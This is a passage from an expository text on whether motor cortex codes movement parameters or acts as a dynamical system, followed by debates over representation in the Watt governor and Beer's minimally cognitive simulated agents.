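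### Fetz's doubts about single cells

The physiologist Eberhard Fetz questioned this approach in a 1992 article, *Are movement parameters recognizably coded in the activity of single neurons?* He thought experimenters had found coding partly because they looked for it. They picked out the neurons with a recognisable relation to the task and ignored those that had a complicated relation to it or did not respond.

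His best evidence came from cells with a known link to the muscles. Averaging a muscle's electrical activity around the times a neuron fires sometimes reveals a small rise just after the spike, which suggests that the neuron helps to excite that muscle. Even in simple tasks, these cells, which should be the easiest to interpret, fired in many different patterns, often unlike the force the muscle produced.

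Several commentators thought Fetz too pessimistic about recording from single neurons. In *Saving the baby*, he answered that the recordings were essential and that he doubted only their interpretation. As a counterexample to his own doubts, he noted that some of his muscle-linked cells follow steady force more faithfully than the individual motor units that generate it, because a motor unit is silent below a threshold and then saturates. But a neuron that codes the direction of a movement should do so whatever force the movement needs and wherever the hand is, and Fetz wrote that fewer neurons met this standard as experimenters tested more situations. Wang and colleagues later reported that putting a load on the arm changed the preferred direction of most neurons, which supports him on this point.

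Fetz also suggested what the anomalous cells might be doing. One cell's firing might be the command a muscle needs plus some irrelevant fluctuation, and a second cell's might be the same command minus that fluctuation. Neither cell's firing would look like the command, but their sum would be exactly twice the command. He wanted to investigate such possibilities with artificial networks trained on motor tasks, because one can trace a unit's connections and see what it contributes, as Lehky and Sejnowski had done for vision. Kalaska and Crammond replied that picking out network units that resemble neurons involves the same selectivity that Fetz had criticised. Fetz agreed, and said that one would have to check that both the units and the neurons were typical.

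### A population that rotates

The suggestion that motor cortex is a dynamical system also dates from 1992 or earlier, according to the Simons Foundation (2020), but nobody could test it properly without recordings from many neurons. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), began by writing the two views as equations. On the representational view, the firing rate of neuron n at time t is a function of properties of the movement:

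rₙ(t) = fₙ(param₁(t), param₂(t), …)

On the dynamical view, the rates of all the neurons, written together as r, determine how those rates will change, with some input u from outside:

dr/dt = f(r) + u

If the second equation is right, neurons may still appear tuned to direction. Reaches in different directions start the system in different states, so each neuron's firing differs between reaches.

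The simplest version leaves out the input and multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, dX/dt = MX. Churchland and colleagues were interested in matrices that are skew-symmetric, meaning that the diagonal is zero and entries mirrored across it have opposite signs. In two dimensions this gives

dx/dt = −ωy,  dy/dt = ωx

If ω = 2, a state at (3, 0) has velocity (0, 6), at right angles to the line that joins it to the origin. The same is true at every point, since x(−ωy) + y(ωx) = 0, so the state stays at a constant distance from the origin and circles it anticlockwise. A state that starts at (0, 1) goes round in the same direction and takes the same time, but its circle is smaller and it starts a quarter turn ahead. The matrix therefore sets the direction and frequency of the rotation, and the starting state sets its size and phase. A matrix that is not skew-symmetric can also stretch or shrink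 the pattern.

The researchers analysed 469 single-neuron recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys, and 364 recordings from implanted electrode arrays. In each of nine data sets, the monkeys made between 27 and 108 kinds of reach. They waited for a signal before moving, so the cortex had time to prepare. The analysis, called jPCA, averages each neuron's firing over repetitions of a reach and reduces the population's activity to the six patterns that account for most of the variation. It then finds the skew-symmetric matrix that best predicts how the strengths of these patterns change, and plots the data in the plane with the strongest rotation.

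During the first 200 milliseconds of movement-related activity, the population's state rotated in the same direction for every reach, including reaches in opposite directions and those with hand paths that curved clockwise or anticlockwise. The plane with the strongest rotation captured on average 28 per cent of the variance, and two or three such planes together captured 50 to 70 per cent. The activity before each movement largely predicted where on the circle the rotation began. In single neurons, by contrast, tuning before a movement was almost uncorrelated with tuning during it.

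Churchland and colleagues had expected rotation in animals that move rhythmically, and they showed it in a swimming leech's nervous system and a walking monkey's cortex. Reaching is not rhythmic, and the rotation during a reach lasted only about one to one and a half cycles. They proposed that the cortex builds muscle activity by adding rotations together. Two rotations, at 2.8 and 0.3 cycles per second, were enough to reproduce a shoulder muscle's activity in all reaches, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. The size and phase of the rotations could differ freely from reach to reach, which made a good fit easier to get. The result shows that the cortex could produce muscle commands this way, which is all the researchers claimed.

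To test the representational view, they simulated one population of neurons tuned to hand velocity and another tuned to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The activity of these simulated populations did not rotate consistently, and neither did the recorded muscle activity.

### Rotation from the order of firing

If one neuron's firing follows a sine wave and another's follows a cosine, the second peaks a quarter of a cycle before the first, and a plot of one against the other is a circle. In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) suspected that the 2012 result showed little more than this. They sorted 218 of Churchland's neurons by the average time at which each fired most. Activity passed through them like a wave, in roughly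 the same order for all 108 reaches.

Lebedev and colleagues then simulated neurons that had nothing to do with motor cortex. Each produced a single bump of activity with a random height on each reach, one millisecond after the neuron before it. At first jPCA found only noise, because by default it subtracts each neuron's average response across all reaches, and that left very little. When they started the sequence of bumps 150 milliseconds later on half of the reaches, jPCA returned circles. It returned none if all the neurons fired at the same time, whatever the delay.

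The simulation shows that circles are not evidence of anything specific to the control of movement. But under the standard settings, a shared firing order did not produce them on its own. The reaches also had to differ from one another in a way that was coordinated across neurons, and in the simulation the delay created those differences. Churchland's team had aligned their recordings to the start of each movement, which should remove most of any such delay, though perhaps not all of it if cortical activity precedes movement by different amounts on different reaches.

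Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, later distinguished rotation of the activity in a single kind of reach from rotation shared across many kinds. A travelling wave is sufficient to produce rotation in a single kind of reach. Whether the activity rotates together across many kinds depends mostly on how the variation between reaches compares with the variation within them. They conclude that rotations and travelling waves are typically the same phenomenon. If so, a travelling wave is not an alternative to a dynamical explanation, because something must make the neurons fire in sequence, and a network that obeys dX/dt = MX would do so.

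Complicated responses in single neurons do not guarantee rotations in the population. Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018), in *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex during reaching*, compared motor cortex with the neighbouring supplementary motor area, which many researchers associate with sequences and self-initiated movements. Single neurons in the two areas behaved similarly while monkeys reached in eight directions, but rotations were prominent only in motor cortex. But Kuzmina and colleagues list studies that did find rotations in the supplementary motor area, for example while monkeys estimated an interval of time. They also complain that researchers have used the need to keep track of time or context to explain both the presence and the absence of rotations in different areas. If both results can be explained this way, finding rotations does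 little to support any one interpretation.

### A test that scrambles the reaches

Churchland's simulated neurons all had the same delay relative to the hand, whereas real neurons lead or follow its velocity by varying amounts. In *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System than Representational Tuning*, Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016) simulated 200 velocity-tuned neurons with realistic delays (standard deviation 72 milliseconds). The activity of this population rotated much like that of the real one. Movement codes could therefore explain the rotations too, so the researchers needed another test to distinguish the two explanations.

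The test relies on the fact that in a dynamical system, each reach's starting state determines what every neuron does next. Suppose that two neurons, A and B, form a rotating system, and four reaches start it at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). All four paths turn anticlockwise. Swapping neuron B's responses to the first and third reaches makes those two paths turn clockwise while the other two still turn anticlockwise, so no single rotation fits the data. Yet each neuron has the same set of responses as before, and the overall correlation between A and B over a full cycle is still zero.

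With velocity-tuned neurons, the rotation comes from B's constant delay relative to A. Swapping B's responses between reaches doesn't change the delay, so the rotation should survive. Michaels and colleagues reassigned responses at random in this way, separately for each neuron, and adjusted the result until the correlations among neurons were at least 95 per cent similar to the original ones. They repeated this 1,000 times for the main comparison and asked how often the scrambled data rotated as well as the original:

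| Simulated population | Fit of a pure rotation, relative to the best unrestricted matrix | p-value from the scrambling test |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to velocity, with varied delays | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Tuned to position, velocity, acceleration and jerk, with varied delays | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Dynamical model | 0.97 | below 0.001 |

A low p-value means that the rotation depended on which responses went with which reach. The monkey recordings gave significant results, as the dynamical model did, so Michaels and colleagues favour the dynamical explanation.

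The conclusion depends on the alternatives they tried. The richer tuning model came fairly close to the usual threshold of 0.05, and a more elaborate one might pass. Lebedev and colleagues also object that jPCA can fail on scrambled data for technical reasons, as it did on their own simulated wave. But it doesn't fail on all scrambled data, since the velocity-tuned population still rotated after scrambling. Kuzmina and colleagues report that a later, more complex shuffling method also indicated that the dynamical structure was not a by-product of simpler features.

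Michaels and colleagues then trained an artificial network as a dynamical system. It received the location of a target and a signal to wait, and learned to output the velocity of a reach once the signal ended. Many of its 200 units appeared to be tuned to direction. Some kept the same tuning from preparation to movement, while others changed or reversed it. Tuning can thus arise in a system that nobody designed to have it. This explains how Georgopoulos could find tuning in a cortex that works by dynamics, but it does not show that the cortex works that way.

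### Rotations without recurrent connections

Many researchers took the rotations as a sign that motor cortex generates movements by itself, through connections among its own neurons. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with a network that moved a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The network learned to hold the hand in place when something pushed it. Its only input was feedback about the joints and muscles, delayed by 50 milliseconds.

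Activity in the network's output layer rotated at 2.0 and 0.7 cycles per second in two planes, which together captured 60 per cent of the variance. A pure rotation explained 55 per cent of how the activity changed, compared with 27 per cent in typical control data. When Kalidindi and colleagues removed the connections within each layer and retrained the network, its activity still rotated. Activity could no longer circulate inside the network, so the rotation had to come from the feedback loop between the network and the arm. They could also predict the original network's rotations almost perfectly from the sensory feedback alone.

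When monkeys resisted similar pushes, the activity of 553 motor cortex neurons showed clear rotations. Activity in the somatosensory cortex, which receives information from the skin, joints and muscles, also showed clear rotations, both in this task and during ordinary reaches.

In Churchland's reaches, unlike the pushes, the rotation begins just before the hand moves, so feedback about the movement cannot start it. But other parts of the brain could still drive the cortex at that point, and Kalidindi and colleagues cite evidence that movement depends on input from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. Many such arrangements could produce the same average activity in one area. *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* (Galgali, Sahani and Mante, 2023) therefore examines how activity varies from trial to trial around its average path, because how a small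 deviation grows or fades reveals more about the circuit's own dynamics.

Kalidindi and colleagues question the decision to leave the input, u, out of the equation. This does not bring back the idea that each neuron codes a property of the movement. A feedback controller is also a dynamical system, but one that extends beyond the motor cortex, like the fly in its hot chamber.

### Asking monkeys to reverse the sequence

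A brain-computer interface allows a more direct test than the recordings and simulations discussed so far, because the experimenter chooses the rule by which recorded activity moves a cursor. Many patterns of activity could produce the same arm movement, and nobody can list them all, but with an interface the experimenter knows exactly which patterns have the same effect on the cursor. *Constraints on neural redundancy* reports that monkeys did not use these equivalent patterns freely. The part of their activity that had no effect on the cursor was coupled to the part that did.

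In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, Oby and colleagues (2025) extended this approach from single patterns to sequences. They first observed the paths that population activity naturally took in motor cortex, then challenged the monkeys to depart from them, including by going through the same states in reverse order. The monkeys failed, even though, according to Carnegie Mellon University, they could see the effect of their activity and earned rewards for success.

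If the neurons simply signal the intended movement, a monkey that wants the cursor to retrace its path should be able to produce the signals in reverse. In the rotating system above, by contrast, the state at (3, 0) always moves towards positive y, and an outside input would have to overpower this tendency at every step to send it the other way. The dynamical view predicts the monkeys' failure. This seems to be the best evidence for that view so far, because the researchers tried to break the pattern instead of only describing it.

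However, the monkeys may have failed for other reasons, such as not finding the right strategy or needing longer to learn it. Orsborn (2025) concludes more cautiously in her commentary, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, that the dynamics "cannot change rapidly", which leaves open what extended practice might do. The experiment also doesn't show where the constraint comes from. The cursor followed brain activity and not the arm, so feedback from a moving limb is an unlikely source, but loops between the motor cortex and other brain areas are a plausible one.

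### Is the prepared state a representation?

Churchland and colleagues reject the idea that motor cortex represents movement parameters, but their own account includes something very like a representation. Before the monkey moves, the population settles into a state that differs systematically between reaches and determines how the rotation unfolds. If their account is correct, this prepared state meets Thomson and Piccinini's conditions for a motor representation, though recordings alone can't establish that it causes the movement.

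The disagreement is therefore narrower than the labels suggest. The recordings are evidence against a code in which each neuron's firing represents the same property of the movement from moment to moment, but the cortex could still contain a plan of the reach before it happens. The dynamical account explains how such a plan could turn into muscle activity. However, Wang and colleagues think the dynamical approach has so far been better at describing and displaying population activity than at linking it to behaviour, and that the older tuning models provided a closer link.

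### What a working decoder shows

People with paralysis have moved cursors and robotic arms using decoders, some of them based on the population vector. As with any decoding, this success shows only that the neural activity contains the information the decoder uses, not that the decoder has found the brain's own code.

Michaels and colleagues decoded the direction of the reach from their artificial network with a population vector, although the preferred directions of its units were very unstable and no step in the network summed them. In monkeys, Lara and colleagues likewise found that population vectors from the motor cortex and the neighbouring area were similar in length and pointed about equally well towards the target, although the dynamics of the two areas differed greatly. Someone with only the decoder's output would have concluded that both areas do the same job.

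In daily use, the user sees the cursor and can correct its errors. A decoder based on a wrong assumption may therefore still work well if the user learns to compensate.

Comparing decoders is more informative than showing that one works, because every decoder assumes something about which patterns of activity can occur and how one follows another. In *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding*, Perkins, Amematsro and colleagues designed a decoder around recent findings about the geometry of population activity. They reasoned that if those findings are correct, it should outperform standard methods that make other assumptions, and they report high performance. This is evidence about the structure of the activity, but not about what the activity causes.

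Brette's criticism of neural codes applies here in an unusually literal way. In a prosthesis, the firing of these neurons functions as a velocity signal because engineers built a device that uses it as one. The arm's own muscles receive their commands through the spinal cord, whose circuits combine the cortex's output in their own way, and a decoder's accuracy does not show how.

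## The Watt governor and Beer's simulated agents

Arguments about the monkey's motor cortex remain unsettled partly because nobody can observe everything that drives it. Philosophers and modellers have therefore also argued from systems simple enough to understand completely. The most famous is the centrifugal governor, which James Watt fitted to steam engines in the late eighteenth century. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the governor regulates an engine's speed without representations, and that minds may be more like it than like digital computers.

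### Two ways to govern a steam engine

A factory's steam engine speeds up when the boiler pressure rises or somebody disconnects a machine, and slows down when the pressure falls or somebody connects one. To keep the speed steady, the valve that lets in the steam has to be adjusted continually. Watt did this with a device borrowed from windmills. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle, and two arms with metal balls at their ends hang from hinges on the spindle. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

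For contrast, van Gelder imagined a governor that works like a computer program:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, and calculate how far to move the valve.
4. Move the valve and start again.

Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, defended an earlier version of van Gelder's argument and listed the parts such a machine would need, including a speed meter, a pressure meter, units that do the calculations, and an executive that keeps the steps in order. The parts pass representations to one another. For instance, the speed meter sends a figure for the speed to the unit that calculates the discrepancy.

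Van Gelder thought that representation, computation, work in ordered steps and division into specialised units usually come together, but he found none of them in Watt's governor. The arms rise, the valve closes and the engine slows down at the same time, with no separate stages of measuring, calculating and acting. No part stores the desired speed, which depends on the proportions of the arms and the linkage. The governor doesn't restore exactly the same speed after a lasting increase in load, because the valve then has to stay further open. This requires the arms to hang lower, which they do only if the engine runs a little slower.

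### The equation for the arms

Van Gelder described the arms by an equation:

θ″ = n²ω² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, θ′ is how fast that angle is changing, and θ″ is its acceleration. The engine turns at ω radians per second (a full turn is about 6.3 radians), n is the gearing between engine and spindle, l is the length of an arm, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r is the friction at the hinges. The spinning spindle throws the balls outwards, which gives the term with ω. Gravity pulls them back down, and friction opposes their movement.

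When the arms come to rest, θ′ and θ″ are both zero. Either they hang straight down or

cos θ = g/(l n²ω²)

With arms half a metre long and n = 1, this gives the following angles:

| Engine speed (radians per second) | g/(l n²ω²) | Resting angle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.23 | 0° (the arms hang down) |
| 5 | 0.78 | 38° |
| 6 | 0.55 | 57° |
| 7 | 0.40 | 66° |

The arms do not lift until the engine exceeds about 4.4 radians per second, because no angle has a cosine above 1. Above that speed, equal increases in speed raise the arms by smaller and smaller angles.

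The calculation treats the engine's speed as fixed, which it would be only if somebody disconnected the arms from the valve. With the linkage in place, engine and governor are coupled. As Wheeler puts it, the engine's speed sets a term in the governor's equation, while the arm angle, through the valve, sets a term in the engine's. Van Gelder left the engine's equation unspecified. A simple version, for an engine under constant load, is

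ω′ = −c(θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the angle at which the steam exactly balances the load, and c is how strongly the valve acts on the engine. If θ₀ is 38°, the engine can run steadily only at 5 radians per second.

The engine may never settle at the right speed. If the arms swing too freely, they overshoot, the valve closes too far, the engine slows too much, and the speed oscillates around the right value with larger and larger swings. With these numbers, the system settles after a small disturbance if and only if r is greater than about half of c, so a governor without friction would fail to settle.

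### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

Many people first think that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, and that this is why the governor works. Van Gelder called this view tempting but misleading, and gave four arguments against it. The philosopher William Bechtel answered each argument in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

Van Gelder began by observing that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, which suggests that the notion explains nothing. Bechtel thinks that what matters is whether the explanation relies on one state standing in for another, whatever words it uses. The flywheel's speed can't push a valve, so Watt added a spindle and arms to turn the speed into an arm angle that could. According to Bechtel, nobody bothers to say that the angle stands for the speed because the device is so simple that everyone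 sees it. It is also the first thing one would point out to someone who didn't understand how the governor works.

Van Gelder also argued that even if the angle does correlate with the speed, correlation is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, and thinks a state represents something when another part of the system uses the state because of the information it carries. In the governor, the valve uses the angle in this way.

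Van Gelder then denied that arm angle and engine speed are properly correlated, except when the system has settled. Suppose that the engine jumps from 5 to 6 radians per second. The arms are still at 38°, and even without friction they reach only about 40° a tenth of a second later, which is the angle for a steady speed of just over 5. The arms are already moving the valve while they catch up. As Wheeler points out, the governor matters most during these periods of change, so a correlation that holds only outside them cannot explain how it succeeds.

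Bechtel replies that a representation can lag behind what it represents and be wrong in the meantime. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, in which engineers build an alarm for radiation leaks and no leak ever occurs. Every alarm it gives is false, yet each one still represents a leak, because that is what the device is for. If we treat the angle as an outdated reading of the speed, we can roughly explain why a governor might overshoot, since the valve is responding to a speed the engine no longer has. But we need the two equations to work out whether the oscillation will grow or die away.

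Van Gelder's remaining argument, which he considered the deepest, was that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other. He thought this relationship too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another, so he called representation "the wrong sort of conceptual tool". Bechtel sees no conflict, because something can stand in for a speed and also help to change it. The fly's compass supports Bechtel, since the bump steers the fly and moves as the fly turns, yet still represents the fly's heading.

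The governor, like the fly's thermosensors, can do less than the compass, which keeps its reading without a landmark. If somebody disconnects the governor's spindle from the flywheel, the spindle slows to a stop, the arms drop, and the governor loses all trace of how fast the engine was going.

### The price of a minimal notion

Van Gelder and Bechtel define representation in nearly the same way. Van Gelder, following the philosopher John Haugeland, defined a representation as a state that stands in for some other state of affairs and thereby lets a system behave appropriately towards it. But he added that it does so "by virtue of some general representational scheme", and his example of a computational governor shows that he meant separate symbols that the machine compares and calculates with. Bechtel requires only something that carries information and something that uses it, so the Watt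 governor's arms count as representations under his definition, though not under one that requires symbols.

Van Gelder and Bechtel agree on every physical fact about the governor, so their disagreement is mostly about what to call a representation. *What else could it be?* (2010), a blog post that favours van Gelder's side, says that the cognitive scientists Eric Dietrich and Arthur Markman also hold that the angle represents the speed. Their notion of representation is also broad, covering any internal state that carries information and mediates between a system and its surroundings. A later post on the same blog, *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), admits that Bechtel may have been right on one point.

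Bechtel accepts that his notion puts representations almost everywhere. In fermentation, cells break down sugar for energy, and a molecule called ADP, which builds up when energy runs low, keeps the process going. By Bechtel's standard, ADP represents the cell's need for energy. This is the kind of result that Ramsey's job description challenge was meant to prevent, because "causal mediator" seems to describe ADP and the governor's arms equally well.

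The word "representation" adds a little to the description of the governor. If a mechanic holds up the governor's arms while the engine is running at the right speed, the valve closes and the engine slows down. As with the fly's compass, the equations predict what happens, and the notion of representation lets us call it an error. But it is an error because Watt built the governor to keep the engine at the right speed.

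Bechtel suspected that dynamicists object mainly to static, sentence-like representations. Van Gelder and Robert Port had themselves written that states, attractors and whole paths through state space can have representational status in a dynamical model. Their point was that the model's rules operate on numbers, not symbols. If Bechtel is right, the objection concerns only the form of internal states and leaves open whether they stand for things.

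### From a governor to a mind

Even if the governor has no representations, it doesn't follow that minds lack them. In *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, Eliasmith (1997) grants van Gelder's conclusion about the governor but objects to almost everything van Gelder infers from it.

Van Gelder suggested that minds might be more like the governor than like a Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing defined in the 1930s. But a Turing machine is a mathematical object, and mathematicians have proved that it can compute the same things as many other formal systems. It therefore defines a class of systems, and one can ask whether the mind belongs to that class. The governor is a single physical device, and nobody can say which systems are "relevantly similar" to it, so the claim that minds are like it is too vague to test. Unlike a neuron, the governor is also not a plausible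 building block of minds. It is only an illustration, and Eliasmith thinks the ideas it illustrates were already familiar. Researchers who model the mind with artificial neural networks had been saying for years that different kinds of system can do the same task, and that cognition may be dynamical.

Eliasmith also charges van Gelder with inconsistency. Van Gelder said that representation and computation normally come together, but he allowed that dynamical models of cognition may contain representations in the form of attractors, paths or changing arrangements of attractors. Eliasmith asks why, with so many candidates, the governor doesn't have a representation too. Van Gelder's main example of a dynamical theory of thought also fits his position badly. It was a model of motivated decisions by Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, who described what it does as computation carried out by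 a neural system.

In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac thinks that critics of representation have relied too much on intuitions about very simple systems. He proposes the MONIAC, a machine built by the economist Bill Phillips in 1949, as a different model for cognition. Coloured water runs through its tanks and pipes, and the flows stand for taxes, savings and spending in a national economy. The water moves as continuously as the arms of Watt's governor, and every flow affects the others. Yet the machine was useful only because its flows represented money. It is a clear counterexample to the idea that continuous mutual influence rules out representation, though people outside the machine interpreted its flows.

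### Tasks that are hungry for representations

In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that the Watt governor is a poor guide to cognition because engine speed always acts on its spindle, whereas much of what people think about is not always present. They described two kinds of "representation-hungry" problem.

The first kind, such as planning next year's holiday, concerns things that are absent. The second kind involves things that are present but have no physical property in common. Somebody told to carry the valuables out of a burning house has to treat a painting, a passport and a ring alike, even though no simple sensor responds to value. In both cases the person needs some internal state that takes the place of a physical signal.

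Clark and Toribio's argument limits what can be concluded from the governor, but doesn't show that all apparently hungry tasks are as hungry as they look. Bechtel credits dynamicists with making researchers ask, for each piece of behaviour, whether it really requires high-level representations. The argument also gives no reason to think that the internal states will be symbols. A dynamical system can respond to something that has gone, as long as the thing left the system in a different state. Consider a single artificial neuron whose state y obeys

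dy/dt = −y + 8σ(y − 4) + I

where I is the input from outside and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The neuron excites itself. With no input it has two stable states, at about 0.2 and 7.8, and a tipping point between them at 4. If it starts in the low state and an input of 3 arrives, y climbs past 4. Once the input ends, y settles at 7.8 and stays there. The neuron now differs from one that never received the input, and later neurons can act on the difference. An engineer would call this a one-bit memory. Whether to call it a representation depends, as before, on what the rest of the system does with it.

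### An agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist who studies simulated animals, wanted cases more interesting than the governor but small enough to analyse completely. He calls the behaviour of his agents "minimally cognitive". In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), an agent moves left and right along the bottom of a two-dimensional world to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds.

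The agent senses through seven rays that fan out upwards, each of which gives a stronger signal the closer the object is. The sensors feed five interneurons, all connected to one another, and these drive two motor neurons that push the agent in opposite directions. Every neuron follows an equation of the type above, with inputs from other neurons added:

τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + bⱼ) + Iᵢ

The constant τ sets how slowly a neuron responds, w how strongly one neuron affects another, and b how easily a neuron becomes active. Beer used a genetic algorithm to set these values, without specifying how the agent should distinguish the shapes. The algorithm tested many networks on falling objects, copied the more successful ones with small random changes, and repeated this over many generations.

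The best agent moves until the object is roughly overhead, then scans from side to side beneath it. If the object is a circle, the scanning narrows and the agent stays underneath; if it is a diamond, the agent eventually moves away. Scanning is part of how the agent tells the shapes apart, not a separate step before it decides, because its sensor readings depend on how it moves and its movement depends on those readings.

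Beer analysed this at three levels. He first studied the nervous system, body and environment as a single system, whose paths through state space start close together for the two shapes and separate as the object falls. To find out why they separate, he then treated agent and environment as two coupled systems. He held an object still at each possible position relative to the agent and worked out the velocity at which the agent would finally settle, which differs between circles and diamonds. The agent never reaches these velocities in a real trial, because the object keeps falling and the agent keeps moving, but they show the direction in which its state tends to move at each moment. Finally, he traced these tendencies to the properties of particular neurons and connections.

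Beer also swapped the object for the other shape during its fall. The agent responded to the new shape if the swap came early and to the old one if it came late. Its "decision" was spread over a period of interaction with the object, rather than made at a single instant.

Beer's simulated agent is a much better case for the dynamical view than the governor. The agent sorts objects into categories, and Beer could explain how without finding a neuron that signals "circle". He took this as a challenge to traditional notions of representation. But the agent's internal states must differ between circles and diamonds, or it could not treat them differently. A probe fitted to those states late in a trial would very probably distinguish the two shapes, and the states do affect the agent's movements. By Bechtel's standards, they may well represent shape. Beer's explanation challenges the narrower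 idea that the agent first builds a representation of the shape and then acts on it.

The task is also not very representation-hungry, because the object is in view almost throughout and the sensors can detect physical differences between circles and diamonds.

### Agents that have to remember

Beer and his colleagues also studied tasks that required memory. Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer (2007) evolved agents in an environment with two "smells" and two kinds of "food", one edible and one not. An agent could use the smell to predict which food was coming and open or close its mouth in time. But the pairing of smells with foods changed without warning, and the agent could detect the change only from the good or bad result of eating. To succeed, it had to learn the current pairing and relearn it when it changed.

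The simplest successful networks had three neurons. The researchers recorded the state of one such network at the end of each smell and each result, and found that the states fell into distinct clusters. They treated each cluster as a single state and summarised the network as a finite state machine, which has a few discrete states and rules for moving between them. The machine had two cycles, one for each pairing of smells and foods. A bad result moved the network from one cycle to the other.

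Van Gelder may be right that the governor's smooth operation can be divided into steps only arbitrarily, since the governor has one resting point and always heads towards it. The learning network changes just as smoothly, but its state can move towards several different regions, and these provide a basis for dividing its operation into steps. The researchers warned that the machine only summarises the network's normal behaviour and isn't equivalent to its dynamics. But the summary does capture the network's real dependence on a trace of past results. The network needs this trace because the smell alone does not reveal which rule is in force, and the trace helps determine whether the mouth opens.

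In *Information Processing and Dynamics in Minimally Cognitive Agents* (2015), Beer and Paul Williams went further and analysed one kind of agent in two ways. The agent watches one object fall, the cue, and then has to catch or avoid a second falling object, the probe, depending on whether it is larger or smaller than the cue. The cue has gone by then, so the right response depends partly on an object that is no longer present.

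For the dynamical analysis, Beer and Williams fixed the agent's sensory input at its current value at each moment of the probe's fall and calculated where the network would settle. (The table of arm angles above shows the same analysis for the governor, with the engine's speed fixed.) Early in the fall there is only one attractor, and all trials head towards it. Later a bifurcation produces two attractors, one for catching and one for avoiding, and the trials separate according to the network's state at that point.

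The other analysis used *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If four cue sizes are equally likely, the initial uncertainty about the size is 2 bits. A neuron that is active after only the two larger sizes rules out half the possibilities, so it carries 1 bit about the size. Beer and Williams tracked mutual information over time to see which neurons carried information about the cue after it had disappeared, and when a neuron came to carry information about the *relative* size of cue and probe. One neuron carried most of this information while the paths for catching and avoiding were furthest apart.

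Neither analysis can replace the other, and Beer and Williams regard them as complementary. A path through state space describes what happens on a single trial, but mutual information can't be calculated from one trial because it depends on how the neuron's state varies across all the cue sizes the agent might have seen.

Together, the two analyses also come closer to answering the question about representation than either does alone. The information measure shows that some internal state depends on the absent cue, but van Gelder and Bechtel both found such a correlation insufficient on its own. The dynamics show that the difference in state helps determine which way the agent goes when the attractors split. Clark and Toribio said such a task would require a state that varies with something absent and guides the response to it, and the agent has one without symbols or separate steps of calculation.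 But Beer and Williams could measure every variable and rerun every trial, and the agents are far simpler than any animal, so their success doesn't show that brains can be analysed in the same way.

### Description or explanation?

In 2011 the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver raised another objection to dynamical models, separate from the question of representation. They argued that many of these models describe behaviour without explaining it. A falling barometer lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it, and an equation that correctly predicts behaviour may not explain it either. They held that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism responsible, and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between those parts.

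Their main target was a model of finger movements by Haken, Kelso and Bunz (1985). People who wag both index fingers slowly can do it in phase, with the same muscles on each side contracting together, or in antiphase, with the muscles alternating. If they start in antiphase and speed up, at some point they switch to moving in phase, and they do not switch back as soon as they slow down. The model has one variable, φ, for how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle:

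dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Moving in phase (φ = 0) is always stable. Antiphase (φ = 180°) is stable only if b is more than a quarter of a. Suppose a is 1 and a small slip takes the fingers to 170°. If b is 0.5, φ increases and the fingers return to antiphase. If b is 0.2, φ decreases and they move towards being in phase. The equation reproduces the switch if we assume that b/a falls as the fingers speed up. But φ is a relation between two fingers, not a part of the nervous system, so Kaplan and Craver consider the model a precise description of what still needs explaining.

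Bechtel had made a similar distinction in 1998, with more sympathy for the dynamicists. He separated mechanistic explanations, which describe a system's parts and what each contributes, from explanations that derive an event from a general law. He placed Townsend and Busemeyer's model of decisions in the second group because its variables include how much a person values an outcome, which is not a component of anything. He thought both kinds were legitimate, and that researchers can learn from a good law what a mechanism has to account for.

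The objection does not apply to dynamical models in general. In the governor's equation, θ is the angle of a real arm and r is the friction at a real hinge. Bechtel points out that the governor divides easily into engine, spindle arms and valve linkage, which work on different physical principles. Beer's equations have a variable for each neuron and a constant for each connection. The philosopher Carlos Zednik argued in 2011 that some dynamical models, including Beer's, are mechanistic explanations, while the finger model explains behaviour by a law.

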